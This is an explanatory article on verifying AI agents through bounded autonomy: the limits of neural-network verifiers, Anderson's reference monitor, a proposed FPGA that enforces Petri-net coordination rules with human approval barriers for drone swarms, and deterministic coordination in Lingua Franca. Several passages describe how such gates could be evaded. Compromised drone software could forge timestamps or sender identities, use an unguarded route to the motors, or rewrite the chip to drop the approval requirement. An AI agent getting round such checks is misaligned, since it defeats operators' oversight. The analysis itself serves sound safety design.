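# Hardware-enforced limits and bounded autonomy as a way to verify AI agents

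## What does it mean to verify an AI agent, and why not verify the model itself?

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions through tools, messages or actuators, using a learned model for at least part of the choice. For example, an operator might type "check the six pylons by the river and come back" to a drone that inspects power lines. A language model turns the request into waypoints and camera commands, and a conventional flight controller flies the route. After each leg, the model receives new readings and may change the plan. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent takes in an observation, retrieves what it has stored, proposes an action, passes the proposal through a check, executes it and updates its memory.

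Calling this drone "verified" could mean three different things. It could mean that the design meets a written specification, such as "the drone never flies above 120 metres". It could mean that the drone is below 120 metres now and that something will stop it from climbing further. Or it could mean that after a crash, an investigator can reconstruct what the sensors reported, which command the model issued and which component acted on it. These claims need different evidence, and establishing one doesn't establish the others. A proof about the design assumes that the altimeter works. A drone can stay within its limits all year without leaving a usable log, and even a perfect log doesn't mean that the flight was safe.

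### The basic terms

Verification means checking a system against its specification, the written statement of what it must and must not do. Validation means checking that the specification was the right one. A drone that never exceeds its specified limit of 120 metres passes verification, but it fails validation if the pylons it has to inspect are 130 metres tall. An audit examines records to establish what a system did and whether it kept to the rules. Certification is a decision by an authority, such as an aviation regulator, that the evidence is good enough for a particular use.

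Most requirements on a running system are either safety or liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a drone flying above 120 metres. Every violation shows up after finitely many steps, so anyone watching the altimeter can see when the drone breaks the limit. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the drone landing. No observer can ever catch a violation, because the drone might still land later. Adding a deadline turns this requirement into a safety property. If the drone must land within 30 minutes, an observer can see at minute 30 whether it has failed to do so.

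A system is deterministic if the same inputs, with the same timing, always produce the same sequence of events. Language-model agents usually aren't deterministic, because the model draws each piece of its output at random from a probability distribution. Xu also points to tool failures as a source of variation. Determinism would help an investigator replay a flight, but it wouldn't let anyone predict what the model would do with a request that nobody has tried.

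Engineers have several established ways to check such properties. In model checking, a program explores every state that a finite model of the system can reach and looks for one that breaks the specification. In theorem proving, a person or a program writes a logical proof that the specification holds, and software checks each step. Both often use temporal logic, a formal language for specifying how events may follow one another, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In runtime verification, a monitor checks a single execution against the specification as it happens, so the result does not cover executions that have not occurred.

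The hardware in these designs is often a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose digital circuits an engineer can configure after manufacture. An ordinary processor fetches instructions from memory and shares its time among programs, so the same check can take longer on some runs than on others, depending on cache contents and interrupts. On an FPGA, the engineer can give the check its own circuit, and design software confirms beforehand that every signal settles within one clock tick. A five-stage check on a 100-megahertz clock then takes 50 nanoseconds every time, as long as the circuit does not have to wait for outside memory. Anyone who can load a new configuration can change the circuit, so access to the loading port matters as much as the design.

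### What neural-network verifiers can prove

The model is the unpredictable part of an agent, so it is the obvious part to verify. A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, and researchers have built tools that prove properties of such functions, usually that every input in a given region produces an output that satisfies a given condition. A typical tool starts from the permitted range of each input and computes, layer by layer, upper and lower bounds on what every neuron can produce. If the bounds on the output rule out a violation, the property is proved. If they are too loose, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and repeats the process until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

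The historical test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small neural networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to avoid collisions. Each has 300 neurons in six layers. It takes five inputs describing the aircraft's situation and scores five possible advisories, and the one with the lowest score is chosen. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original attempts to verify ten properties of these networks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. Verification is hard even at this size because a neuron of the common ReLU type is either off or passes its input through, so 300 of them allow up to 2^300 combinations. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of its 186 ACAS Xu problems.

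These methods now work on more than toy networks. In the competition's main track, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (about 94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, settled 3,108. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

The tools proved narrower properties than those totals suggest. Many of the problems concern local robustness, which means that if a network classifies a certain image correctly, it still does so when every pixel changes by at most some small amount. Others concern monotonicity (a larger input never gives a smaller output), the stability of a controller, or an output range. For instance, one requirement in a benchmark from the aerospace company Collins is that the predicted remaining lifetime of an aircraft component falls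 within an expected range whenever the sensor readings fall within theirs. All of these properties are defined in terms of numerical inputs and outputs.

Language models are also harder to verify because of their architecture. They are transformers, networks in which each position in a sequence draws on the others through a mechanism called attention, and attention is harder to bound than simple layers. The competition's benchmark for vision transformers used two networks that its proposers had deliberately made shallow and narrow. These had 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, whereas large language models have billions or more. The two networks classified only about 60% of unaltered images correctly, and the property to be verified allowed each pixel to change by 1/255 of its range.

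Some of the gap comes from limited computing time and may shrink. In a separate test of networks that researchers had trained specifically to be provably robust, α,β-CROWN ran out of its 1,000 seconds on only 2,994 of 60,000 problems. But the training had drawbacks. For the larger of two permitted changes to small colour photographs, one such network classified 57% of images correctly and was proven robust on only 35%. The verifiers may also be unreliable. Many assume exact real-number arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds, so answers very close to a boundary can depend on the software that runs the network. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues name proofs that a separate program can check as a longer-term goal for the competition.

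### Why this falls short for a language model

The competition's closest benchmark to a chatbot involves classifying sentences. One of its tasks is to recognise when a user wants to know whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters then labels the list. The benchmark's proposers generated rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box around the resulting numbers, and had the tools prove that everything in the box gets the same label. The proof covers only the classifier, not the language model, so it doesn't guarantee that a rewording the proposers did not think of will land in the box.

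*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) defines verifying a property R of a model M over a set of inputs D as showing that R(M(w)) = 1 for every w in D. If D is every sequence of up to n tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), its size grows exponentially with n. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 sequences of 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. A verifier that can only send inputs to the model and look at the outputs must, in the worst case, test a number of inputs proportional to the size of D.

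That bound does not apply to tools that examine the model's internals, such as α,β-CROWN, and it loosens when the inputs have a compact description. Checking an agent whose operator can only fill in blanks on a form is a much smaller problem than checking one whose operator can type anything. Agarwal and colleagues propose using weighted automata, simple machines with finitely many states that existing methods can analyse. However, their reduction covers only a single-layer transformer, and it fills a table with a row and a column for every sequence up to a chosen length, so the table grows exponentially with that length. They are sceptical of training the model so that small changes in input can never cause large changes in output, because they argue that this reduces capability and gives guarantees too weak to justify the loss.

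Faster computers would not remove the deeper obstacle, which is that a verifier needs a precise condition to check, and nobody has a formal specification of "acts appropriately". The requirement that the drone keep a considerate distance from people cannot be written as a statement about pixels, because no known formula picks out the images that contain a person. Researchers have found partial workarounds. For a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, one benchmark in the competition adds a second network that generates the images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. The property then has only four inputs and is easy to write down. But a proof of it covers only the images the generator can produce, and whether they match what a real camera records on a wet morning is an empirical question. Proving robustness is another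 partial workaround. It guarantees that the network's answer stays the same near known examples, but not that the answer is right elsewhere.

### Verifying a boundary around the model

The alternative is to leave the model unverified and prove something about what surrounds it. In the loop that Xu describes, each action the model proposes passes through a check before it takes effect. A gate is a mechanism in that position that allows, blocks or replaces each proposed action. If a is the proposed action, G(a) is the gate's output and A is the set of permitted actions, then the claim to prove is that G(a) is in A for every possible a. The model is not part of this claim, so its size, its prompt and whether someone has tricked it make no difference.

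Suppose that each command to the drone consists of a latitude, a longitude and an altitude, and that the gate passes any command for 120 metres or less and replaces every other command with "hold position". If holding position is permitted, it takes a few lines to prove that the drone receives only permitted commands. The proof works only because the gate is a fixed rule. Xu's checks also include critics that are learned models, which would bring back the original problem of verifying a model. The proof also doesn't cover the drone's actual altitude, because a gust can lift a drone that is holding position. Physical systems therefore add runtime assurance, in which a simple trusted controller takes over when an untrusted one is about to leave a safe region. A theory of enforceability determines which rules a gate can impose at all. Where several agents work together, the boundary also has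 to include their rules of interaction, which models such as TB-CSPN, a form of Petri net, represent as tokens moving through a network.

The idea is much older than AI agents. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted to let people with different security clearances share one computer, and some of those people might write hostile programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for an expert panel that testing could not settle whether such a machine was safe. Teams of friendly attackers could reveal flaws, but if a team failed to break in, the only conclusion was that the security of the system was unknown. (No known team had failed.) The panel proposed instead to route every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs through a single mechanism, the reference monitor, which compares it with a list of what that user may do. It set three requirements:

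- The mechanism must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure.

Anderson gave the example of a Honeywell computer of the time, whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself counted as the reference monitor, then at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to check. The same reasoning applies to an agent, with the language model in place of the hostile programmer. A gate that the drone's software can skip, or whose limits the model can rewrite, fails however good its rules are. Anderson also expected that general-purpose systems would need to do this checking in hardware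 to make it fast enough. The report acknowledged that the concept leaves out several things, including the identification of users, physical security, protected communications and hardware that works correctly. A reference monitor also enforces its list even when the list is wrong.

An agent inside such a boundary has bounded autonomy, which means it can choose its actions within limits it cannot change. The drone's model can visit the pylons in any order and photograph them from any side, and it may plan badly, but it cannot issue a command to go above 120 metres.

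Engineers in different fields seem to have converged on this arrangement. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in their July survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, reviewed work on agents in four areas: power systems; vehicles, robots and drones; high-performance computing; and communication networks. They judged that the most credible deployments in all four were bounded. In power systems, the language model interprets a request and plans, while conventional solvers do the numerical work. Robots and drones have safety filters between the planner and the motors. Network agents need checks between reading an operator's intention and changing the configuration, and supercomputing agents need supervision before anyone trusts them to repair a system or move its workload. Al-Refai and colleagues conclude that unrestricted autonomy is not currently viable in any critical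 infrastructure.

This finding is a judgement from the literature, not a comparison of accident rates between bounded and unbounded agents. The choice of fields also favours the result. Al-Refai and colleagues picked these four partly because they have well-defined operating constraints and hard requirements, which make limits easy to write down. The finding is therefore better evidence about drones and power grids than about an agent that answers a company's email. Al-Refai and colleagues also don't treat the boundary as a complete solution, because in their view it moves the risk to the point where the system translates the model's reasoning into an action. They found that this translation is rarely subject to independent, adversarial verification.

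## How would coordination rules built into a chip work?

A gate that checks each agent's commands separately can miss mistakes in how the agents work together. Suppose a mountain-rescue team sends out several drones, and one of them may drop a medical kit only after two others have reported a person at the same spot and a human operator has agreed. Each command could be within its own limits, and the drone could still drop the kit too early or without the operator's agreement. *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, July 2026) proposes that an FPGA enforce rules of this kind, while the agents' reasoning stays in software.

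They argue that real-time autonomous systems fail mainly because messages arrive too late, components interpret the conditions for acting together inconsistently, or someone skips an authorisation step under pressure, rather than because components reason badly. In the rescue team, a report might arrive after the person has moved on. One drone might treat two reports as matching if both came in during the last minute, while another requires them to be no more than a second apart. Or the software might send the drop command without approval because the operator was slow to answer.

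Borghoff and colleagues give no accident data showing that these failures are more common than bad reasoning. But their design depends only on the weaker claim that a team can fail even when each agent reasons correctly, which is hard to dispute. They object to software because agent frameworks coordinate through message queues and remote services, where delays vary and the result can depend on which of two messages arrives first. The coordination is also scattered across many programs, which makes it difficult to audit the system or prove that nothing bypassed a check. Not all software has these problems. For example, software components called reactors handle events in a fixed order of logical time.

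### Petri nets, tokens and guards

The rules come from TB-CSPN (Topic-Based Communication Space Petri Net), a model of coordination that the three researchers developed in earlier papers. A Petri net is a diagram of activities that can run at the same time but sometimes have to wait for each other. It has places, drawn as circles, which hold tokens, and transitions, drawn as rectangles, which move tokens. Arrows connect places to transitions and transitions to places. *Design of Petri Net-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wisniewski, 2021) gives the standard rule that a transition is enabled when all its input places contain a token. When the transition fires, it takes a token from each input place and adds one to each output place. The net's state is the distribution of tokens over its places.

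A net for the rescue team could have four places: heat reports, voice reports, approvals and missions. A single transition, "release", has arrows from the first three places and an arrow to missions. If there is a heat report and an approval, release still cannot fire until a voice report arrives. Firing empties the three input places and puts one token in missions.

In *Human-Artificial Interaction in the Age of Agentic AI*, Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2025) value Petri nets partly because the diagram shows which activities can run in parallel and where they have to wait. Existing tools can also check a net for properties such as whether it can reach a certain state or whether tokens can pile up without limit.

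In a basic Petri net all tokens are identical, so the release transition could combine a heat report from one valley with a voice report from another. Coloured Petri nets fix this by letting tokens carry data. A transition can then have a guard, which is a condition on the data that must be true before the transition fires. A guard on release could require both reports to name the same grid square.

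A net can still leave a choice open. If two heat reports and one voice report all name the same square, release could use either heat report. In *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms*, Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2026) call this "constrained non-determinism" and contrast it with the open-ended responses of a language model. Several transitions may be enabled at once, but the available tokens, the guards and the time limits determine which next steps are possible. This restriction makes model checking easier, but the same reports could still lead to different missions on different runs, so anyone who builds the net into a chip also has to add a rule for choosing.

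### What the chip would handle

The July design has three layers. The top layer is software and contains everything adaptive, including language models, planners and the programs that interpret sensor data. The middle layer is the FPGA, which holds the coordination rules and determines when a group action may go ahead. The bottom layer sits next to the motors and limits thrust or triggers an emergency stop whatever the other layers do. The analogue safety boards in *Guarded Swarms* (2026), an earlier design by the same researchers, are an example of this bottom layer.

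The FPGA never receives the photograph or recording behind a report. Software interprets the data first and sends the chip a short token, which may contain:

- a topic, such as "possible person, heat"
- the identity of the agent that sent it
- a confidence level
- a timestamp
- a time-to-live, after which the token expires
- priority flags.

Borghoff and colleagues don't specify how many bits each field would take. If the topic, agent and confidence took 8 bits each, the timestamp 32, the time-to-live 16 and the priority 4, they would total 76 bits, compared with hundreds of thousands for a compressed photograph. Fixed, short records make it realistic to give the rules their own circuits.

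The chip would route tokens by topic and agent and apply several kinds of rule, none of which requires it to understand what a token means. Time windows require the reports behind a mission to fall within the same period, and temporal gates block tokens that are too old or too early. Threshold rules allow a group decision only when it has enough support, for instance when three of five drones report the same thing with a confidence of at least 0.7. Authorisation barriers block sensitive transitions until a human or a supervising program approves them.

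### A search-and-rescue example

The July paper doesn't give a formula for the time windows, but the August paper does. Borghoff and colleagues let a token created at time t with lifetime ttl contribute until t + ttl. It can combine with another token, created at t′ with lifetime ttl′, if

|(t′ + ttl′) − (t + ttl)| ≤ θ,

where θ is a threshold that the designer picks for the type of decision. In other words, the two expiry times must be close together.

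The numbers in this example are invented. Drone 1 detects a warm shape and sends token A. Drone 2 then picks up a voice and sends token B. The threshold θ is 0.5 seconds, and release also requires an approval token and a confidence of at least 0.7 in each report.

| Token | Topic | Agent | Confidence | Created | Lifetime | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Heat | Drone 1 | 0.80 | 0.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
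| B | Voice | Drone 2 | 0.75 | 1.4 s | 1.0 s | 2.4 s |

The expiry times differ by 0.4 seconds, which is within the threshold. If B arrives as soon as drone 2 creates it, release can fire any time from 1.4 to 2.0 seconds, provided an approval is present. If the operator approves at 1.7 seconds, the chip removes A, B and the approval and creates a mission.

Now suppose a weak radio link delays B until 2.1 seconds. The gap between the expiry times is still 0.4 seconds, but A expired at 2.0, so release cannot fire. B can still pair with another report until it expires at 2.4. If B arrives on time but the operator doesn't approve, release cannot fire either, and the reports expire. The chip can only prevent the system from acting on a late message. That is good when the action is dangerous, but it may harm a person waiting for a medical kit.

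The formula compares when reports expire rather than when the drones made their observations. With lifetimes of 2.0 seconds for heat and 1.0 second for voice, two reports created at the same instant expire 1.0 second apart and cannot combine. To combine, the voice report has to come between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds after the heat report. A designer who wants simultaneous observations to combine would have to compare timestamps or give both kinds of report the same lifetime. An FPGA would enforce the formula exactly as written, so building it into hardware would not reveal the mistake.

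### Why missions cannot outnumber approvals

A net like this also allows a proof that covers every possible sequence of events. Let I be the number of approvals the operator has issued, W the number still waiting, E the number that have expired unused, and R the number of missions released. The claim is that R never exceeds I.

At the start, all four numbers are zero, so R + W + E = I. Issuing an approval adds one to both I and W. When an approval expires, W falls by one and E rises by one. Releasing a mission uses one approval, so W falls by one and R rises by one. No other event changes these numbers, so the equation always holds. Since W and E can't be negative, R ≤ I.

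Software can find such results from the structure of a net. Wisniewski describes a table, the incidence matrix, with a row for each transition and a column for each place. An entry is −1 if firing removes a token from the place, +1 if it adds one and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the operator begins with a fixed stock of blank approvals. For the places blank, waiting, used and expired, the rows are:

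- issue: (−1, 1, 0, 0)
- release: (0, −1, 1, 0)
- expire: (0, −1, 0, 1)

Each row adds up to zero, so the total number of approvals in these four places never changes. The tool doesn't need to explore the states one by one, and the argument holds whatever the language models do.

The proof holds only if release is the only transition that creates missions, only the operator's console can create approvals, and nothing can copy an approval. The drones must also accept missions only from the chip. If their software has another route to the motors, a drone can fly a mission that nobody approved even when the count on the chip is correct. This is Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor must always be invoked.

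Even then, the proof doesn't show that the operator approved this particular mission. An approval meant for a drop in the north valley could release a drop in the south valley unless it names a mission and a guard checks that the mission matches. Borghoff and colleagues list the fields of observation, interpretation and mission tokens, but not of approvals. They do require the approval to fall within the time window, which would limit how long an unused approval could release the wrong drop.

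### The coastal-surveillance case

The August paper applies TB-CSPN to a more serious decision, whether to intercept a suspected hostile drone near a coast. The scenario includes a coastal radar, radio receivers, microphones on buoys, two drones with cameras and one ground vehicle. Here the rules run on a digital coordination node. The "hardware-enforced safety" in the paper's subtitle refers to analogue boards on the vehicles, not to an FPGA.

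Borghoff and colleagues describe a net with nine transitions. Two of them classify the initial sensor signals as suspicious. If these classifications fall within the time window, another transition combines them into a *CandidateTarget* token. A camera observation that confirms a small aircraft turns this into a *ConfirmedThreat* token. The net produces an *InterceptMission* token only when a human operator's authorisation is also present, and divides it into tasks for the vehicles. A single approval therefore covers the actions of several vehicles, and the inequality R ≤ I limits missions rather than individual manoeuvres.

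They also work through three situations in which no interception should happen:

- **Stale evidence.** The camera confirmation arrives after the time window has closed, when the radar and radio tokens have expired or other transitions have used them. There is no valid *CandidateTarget* to combine it with, so the net never forms a *ConfirmedThreat*.
- **Approval withheld.** The evidence is sufficient, but the supervisor declines to authorise an interception, perhaps because the rules of engagement forbid it. The threat assessment remains available for inspection and possible later approval, but the vehicles receive no mission.
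- **Conflicting interpretations.** The program that interprets the radar data reports a possible drone, while the one for radio signals reports likely civilian traffic. The guard requires the evidence to agree, so the transition doesn't fire. Both tokens stay in the net, where a supervisor can see the disagreement.

These arguments rest on the rules of the net, not on experiments. The first two follow directly from those rules, but the third depends on how the designer writes the guard. If a later radio token indicates a likely drone link, the ordinary firing rule lets the net combine it with the radar token even though the civilian-traffic token is still there, because a transition checks only that the tokens it needs are present. To block this, the designer would have to add an explicit check for contrary evidence.

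The August design also requires more trust in software than the July one. Borghoff and colleagues let transitions interpret evidence as well as check it, and they mention that the expressions that compute new tokens could be prompts to generative models. Such a transition would put an unverified model inside the net. The July proposal has a much clearer boundary, because the chip handles only tokens that software has already interpreted.

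### Could anyone build it today?

Nobody seems to have published a working version of TB-CSPN on an FPGA by early December 2026. Borghoff and colleagues state that their July paper has no complete prototype, hardware synthesis results or performance measurements. In synthesis, design software turns a description of a circuit into actual logic, so without it there is no evidence of how large the circuit would be or how fast it could run. Borghoff and colleagues cite an open-source software version of TB-CSPN to show that coordination work grows more slowly than the number of agents, but this doesn't establish the size or speed of a chip.

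Engineers have put simpler Petri nets on FPGAs, though. Wisniewski gives a step-by-step method and applies it to the controller of a multi-robot system. Each place becomes one bit of memory, and each transition becomes a small piece of logic that outputs 1 when all its input places contain a token and any external conditions hold. After the next clock tick, a place contains a token if a transition has just supplied one, or if it already had one and no transition has taken it. The controller behaved as intended both in software simulation and on the FPGA. But these nets allow at most one token in each place, and the tokens carry no data.

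HILECOP, a method for designing critical digital systems such as implantable medical devices, uses priorities to resolve conflicts between competing transitions. *Toward the Formal Verification of HILECOP* (Iampietro, Andreu and Delahaye, 2020) describes how the method automatically translates Petri nets into circuit descriptions for FPGAs. On one edge of each clock cycle, the circuit selects the transitions that will fire, and on the other edge it fires them all at once. If two transitions need the same token, the one with higher priority gets it. The designer must rank all the transitions that could compete, which makes the net deterministic.

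Iampietro and colleagues also wrote the exact rules of these nets in the theorem prover Coq and proved that a simulator follows them. They had not yet proved that the translation into a circuit preserves the net's behaviour. Without that proof, a result such as R ≤ I holds only for the net, and engineers have to trust the translator or test the circuit before applying the result to the chip.

There is less evidence for tokens that carry data. In *Electronic System Design Automation Using High Level Petri Nets*, Rokyta, Fengler and Hummel generated circuit descriptions from more expressive nets and recommended coloured nets for large designs with a regular structure. Work on turning nets into hardware continues. *An ASIC Design Flow for High-Level Synthesis of Asynchronous Circuits* (2026), from October, maps Petri nets to the gates of chips that run without a common clock.

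A chip running TB-CSPN would need all of this, and it would also have to track the age of every token separately, because TB-CSPN attaches time limits to tokens, whereas HILECOP attaches them to transitions. The chip might also have to search for tokens that match. With 50 valid tokens in each of two places, there are 2,500 possible pairs, and a third place of the same size makes 125,000 combinations. The chip could compare them all at once, which takes more circuitry, or in sequence, which takes more time. Its memory is also finite, so the designer must decide what to discard when it is full. These problems don't rule out the design, but a claim that it would meet a particular deadline needs measurements.

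### A false token can pass every check

A more basic objection applies even to a perfectly built chip. Suppose drone 1's model mistakes a sun-warmed rock for a person and reports it with a confidence of 0.95. The token has a permitted topic, a known sender and a recent timestamp, and its confidence is well above the threshold. The chip can't access the image or determine how often the model is right when it reports 0.95. If the token meets the other conditions, the chip lets the mistake through.

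An attacker who controls a drone's software could do more harm by falsifying its tokens. The August paper defines a token's timestamp as the time the token was generated, so if the drone's own software writes the timestamp, the attacker can make old evidence look new. A clock that runs half a second fast would cause a similar problem by accident. If the software can also write any sender into the identity field, one drone could impersonate three and satisfy a rule that needs three of five. Cryptographic signatures could stop the impersonation, but Borghoff and colleagues leave hardware security modules, attestation and tamper protection outside the scope of their August paper. Signatures also wouldn't help in the rock example, because drone 1 did send that token.

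The design partly protects against honest mistakes. If the heat and voice models each raise a false alarm in 5% of cases, and their errors are independent, both are wrong together in only 0.25%. But if two drones run the same model on similar images, their errors may nearly always coincide, and the second report adds little. The chip can check that the reports come from different senders, but not that their errors are independent. The human operator is another safeguard, but a weak one if the operator sees only the same mistaken interpretation. The physical safety layer can stop a drone from crashing into the rock, but can't detect that the drone shouldn't be there.

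Borghoff and colleagues accept much of this. They write that calibration errors, implementation flaws and bad decisions by supervisors can all defeat a particular system, and they present the architecture as a structure for locating and detecting such failures rather than a guarantee against them. This is a reasonable defence for auditing. If the system keeps its tokens, an investigator could trace the wasted drop to drone 1's report and look up the image behind it. The architecture guarantees less about prevention. The chip could ensure that no mission starts without the right kinds of token, at the right times, with an approval, but whether those tokens are true would still depend on the sensors, the models and the people.

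### Problems the designers have not solved

Borghoff and colleagues list several research problems, including how to compress meaning into a short token. The rules can't check anything that software leaves out of the token. If the rescue team's tokens have no field for location, no guard can check that two reports concern the same place. The July paper's list of possible fields doesn't include location. The topic could encode it instead, but then the number of topics would grow with the size of the map. Every extra field makes the chip larger, but leaving one out can make a safety rule impossible to express.

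Fixed priorities make the chip deterministic, but they can also be unfair and starve some agents. Suppose drone 1 has priority and always has a fresh report waiting, while the operator issues one approval every three seconds. Drone 1 gets every approval, and drone 4's reports expire unused. Taking turns would prevent this, but an urgent report could then wait behind a trivial one. Borghoff and colleagues therefore want designers to work out the scheduling policy together with the meaning of the tokens, rather than choosing whatever is fastest in hardware.

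The proofs also do not yet fully account for the timing rules. The July paper attributes liveness to TB-CSPN. In Petri-net theory, as Wisniewski defines it, a net is live if, from any state it can reach, some sequence of firings would enable any given transition. In a live net, a rescue mission therefore always remains possible but may never happen. Lifetimes complicate even this, because tokens can disappear before a transition uses them. Borghoff and colleagues leave a deeper formal analysis of token lifetimes, invariants and mission correctness to future work.

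The hardest problem may be changing the rules during a mission. If a decision needs approval from three of five drones and three of them crash, it can never go ahead unless someone changes the rule to require approval from the two that remain. But if the agents' software can rewrite the chip, a faulty or compromised agent could also remove the approval requirement.

FPGAs allow engineers to replace part of a circuit while the rest keeps running. *Dynamic Partial Reconfiguration of Concurrent Control Systems Specified by Petri Nets* (Wisniewski, 2018) splits a controller into a static part and a replaceable part for this purpose. A designer could keep the approval barrier in the static part and allow changes only to the rules for combining reports. The designer would still have to decide who may authorise a change, what happens to tokens in the part being replaced, and whether the old proofs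 apply to the new net. Borghoff and colleagues describe keeping the hardware guarantees through such changes as an open problem. In their current design, when a safety board forces one vehicle to abort, the others carry on. Borghoff and colleagues would like the abort signal to reach the coordination layer so that the swarm can stop or redistribute the work.

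## What does deterministic coordination guarantee when the agents are unpredictable?

Deterministic coordination guarantees only that a team of agents will do the same thing if their models produce the same reports at the same times. Suppose the rescue team's chip is built and works perfectly. On Monday, drone 1's language model labels a photograph "person", and the team releases a medical kit. On Tuesday, the model labels the same photograph "rock", and the team does nothing. The chip followed its rules both times, but the team responded differently because the model's label changed.

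Prahlad, Fan and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Driving Coach*, express this idea as an equation for a car in which a language model coaches the driver. In slightly simplified notation:

y(t) = F(x, h(t), c(t), a(t))

Here x is the starting state, h(t) is what the driver does at time t, c(t) is the input from the car and its surroundings, and a(t) is the language model's output. Each combination of starting state and input sequence must produce exactly one behaviour y(t). The driver and the model can still be unpredictable, but an engineer can choose any value of a(t), however strange, and find out how the rest of the system responds.

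### Two messages and one bank account

Ordinary software often fails this requirement because its behaviour also depends on which message arrives first. *High-Performance Deterministic Concurrency using Lingua Franca* (Menard, Chorlian and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with an empty bank account. One user deposits 20 and another asks to withdraw 10. A withdrawal succeeds only if it would not make the balance negative. If the deposit arrives first, the withdrawal succeeds and the balance ends at 10; otherwise the withdrawal fails and the balance ends at 20. With ordinary asynchronous messages, the program does not determine the order, so a busy processor can change the result.

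Lingua Franca, a language for coordinating software components, gives each message a timestamp and processes messages in timestamp order. If the deposit has a timestamp of 1 second and the withdrawal has a timestamp of 2 seconds, the account always ends with a balance of 10. If the programmer delays the deposit by 2 seconds, its timestamp becomes 3 seconds and the account always refuses the withdrawal.

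Requests from real customers don't come with timestamps, so the system adds one from a clock when each request arrives. If two people press a button at nearly the same moment, the program doesn't determine whose request comes first. Menard and colleagues therefore treat the timestamps as part of the input. Once those are set, everything that follows has only one possible result.

### Reactors and logical time

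A Lingua Franca program consists of components called reactors. Each has input ports, output ports, private data and reactions, which are pieces of code that run in response to particular events. The programmer writes the reactions in an ordinary language such as C++ or Python. Reactors influence each other only through declared connections between ports, so the compiler can work out which reactions depend on which.

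Every event carries a tag (t, m), where t is its logical time and m is its microstep. Events with a smaller t come first, and among events with the same t, those with a smaller m come first. If two events with the same tag reach the same reactor, its reactions run in the order the programmer wrote them. Reactions in separate reactors can run in parallel when neither depends on the other.

Logical time is only loosely tied to physical time. By default, the system waits until the physical clock has passed an event's tag before processing the event, but may process it later. A logical delay adds a fixed amount to a tag, for example to represent a driver's reaction time. A deadline limits how far the physical clock may run ahead of the tag. If a reaction misses its deadline, separate code called the deadline handler deals with the fault.

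A program can put events in order and still run fast. Menard and colleagues found that Lingua Franca outperformed two popular messaging frameworks on a standard set of benchmarks, Akka by a factor of 1.86 and CAF by a factor of 1.42.

### How long to wait for a late message

Ordering is harder when the components run on several computers, because an earlier message may still be on its way. Paladino, Li and Lee (2026), in *Maxwait*, give a rule for when a component may go ahead and process an event with time t. One of two conditions must hold:

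- Every input has already delivered a message with time t or later. Messages on each connection arrive in order, so nothing earlier can follow.
- The component's own clock reads at least t + maxwait, where maxwait is a limit that the designer chooses.

The right limit depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Paladino and colleagues give the example of an aircraft door that inflates an evacuation slide if anyone opens it while it is armed. At the gate, a vision system checks for a ramp and signals whether the door should disarm, while a separate request signals it to open. If the request to open arrives before the message to disarm, the slide inflates. They recommend setting maxwait to "forever" here, since it is better for the door to stay shut than to open while armed.

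*Exploration of Approaches for Robustness and Safety* (Quiros, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot arm that must react to an emergency stop button within 3 milliseconds (ms), so it can't wait indefinitely for its camera. The design adds a logical delay of 10 ms to the camera's messages. A message sent at time t takes effect at t + 10 ms, so the arm can handle a button press at time t without waiting for that message.

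Both designs rely on assumptions about delays. If a camera message takes 15 ms, the arm may already have processed events with later tags, so the message arrives out of order. Lingua Franca can detect this and run a fault handler, but it can't prevent the delay. Across several computers, determinism therefore holds only while messages arrive within the limits the designer assumed.

### The driving coach

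Prahlad and colleagues tested the approach in April 2026 on a simulated car, with separate reactors for the coach, the driver, the car and the environment. Every 100 ms, the program prompts a Llama 3 language model for a sentence of advice and one of three signals. NONE means no action is needed, WARNING passes the advice to the driver, and ACTUATE makes the coach take over one of the car's controls. If the model takes too long, the deadline handler applies fixed rules instead, such as emergency braking.

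The prompt gives numerical conditions for each signal. For example, the model should choose ACTUATE if the distance value is 25 metres or less and the speed is above 2.5 metres per second. A few lines of ordinary code could apply these conditions perfectly, so the experiment tests whether a model can follow explicit instructions in time more than it tests the model's judgement about driving.

There were three scenarios, each with a fixed script for the driver's behaviour:

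- stopping at a sign 100 metres ahead, from 10 metres per second
- slowing from 18 to 11 metres per second before a speed-limit sign
- checking to the right and changing lanes within 100 metres.

To choose the deadlines, Prahlad and colleagues ran each model 300 times and took its slowest response.

| Model size | Deadline | Stop sign | Speed and lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 186 ms | Car failed to stop | Unsafe driving in both |
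| 8 billion | 250 ms | Car stopped farther from the sign than with the 70-billion model | More instructions and interventions than the 70-billion model |
| 70 billion | 613 ms | Car stopped nearer the sign, with fewer instructions and interventions | Fewer instructions and interventions |

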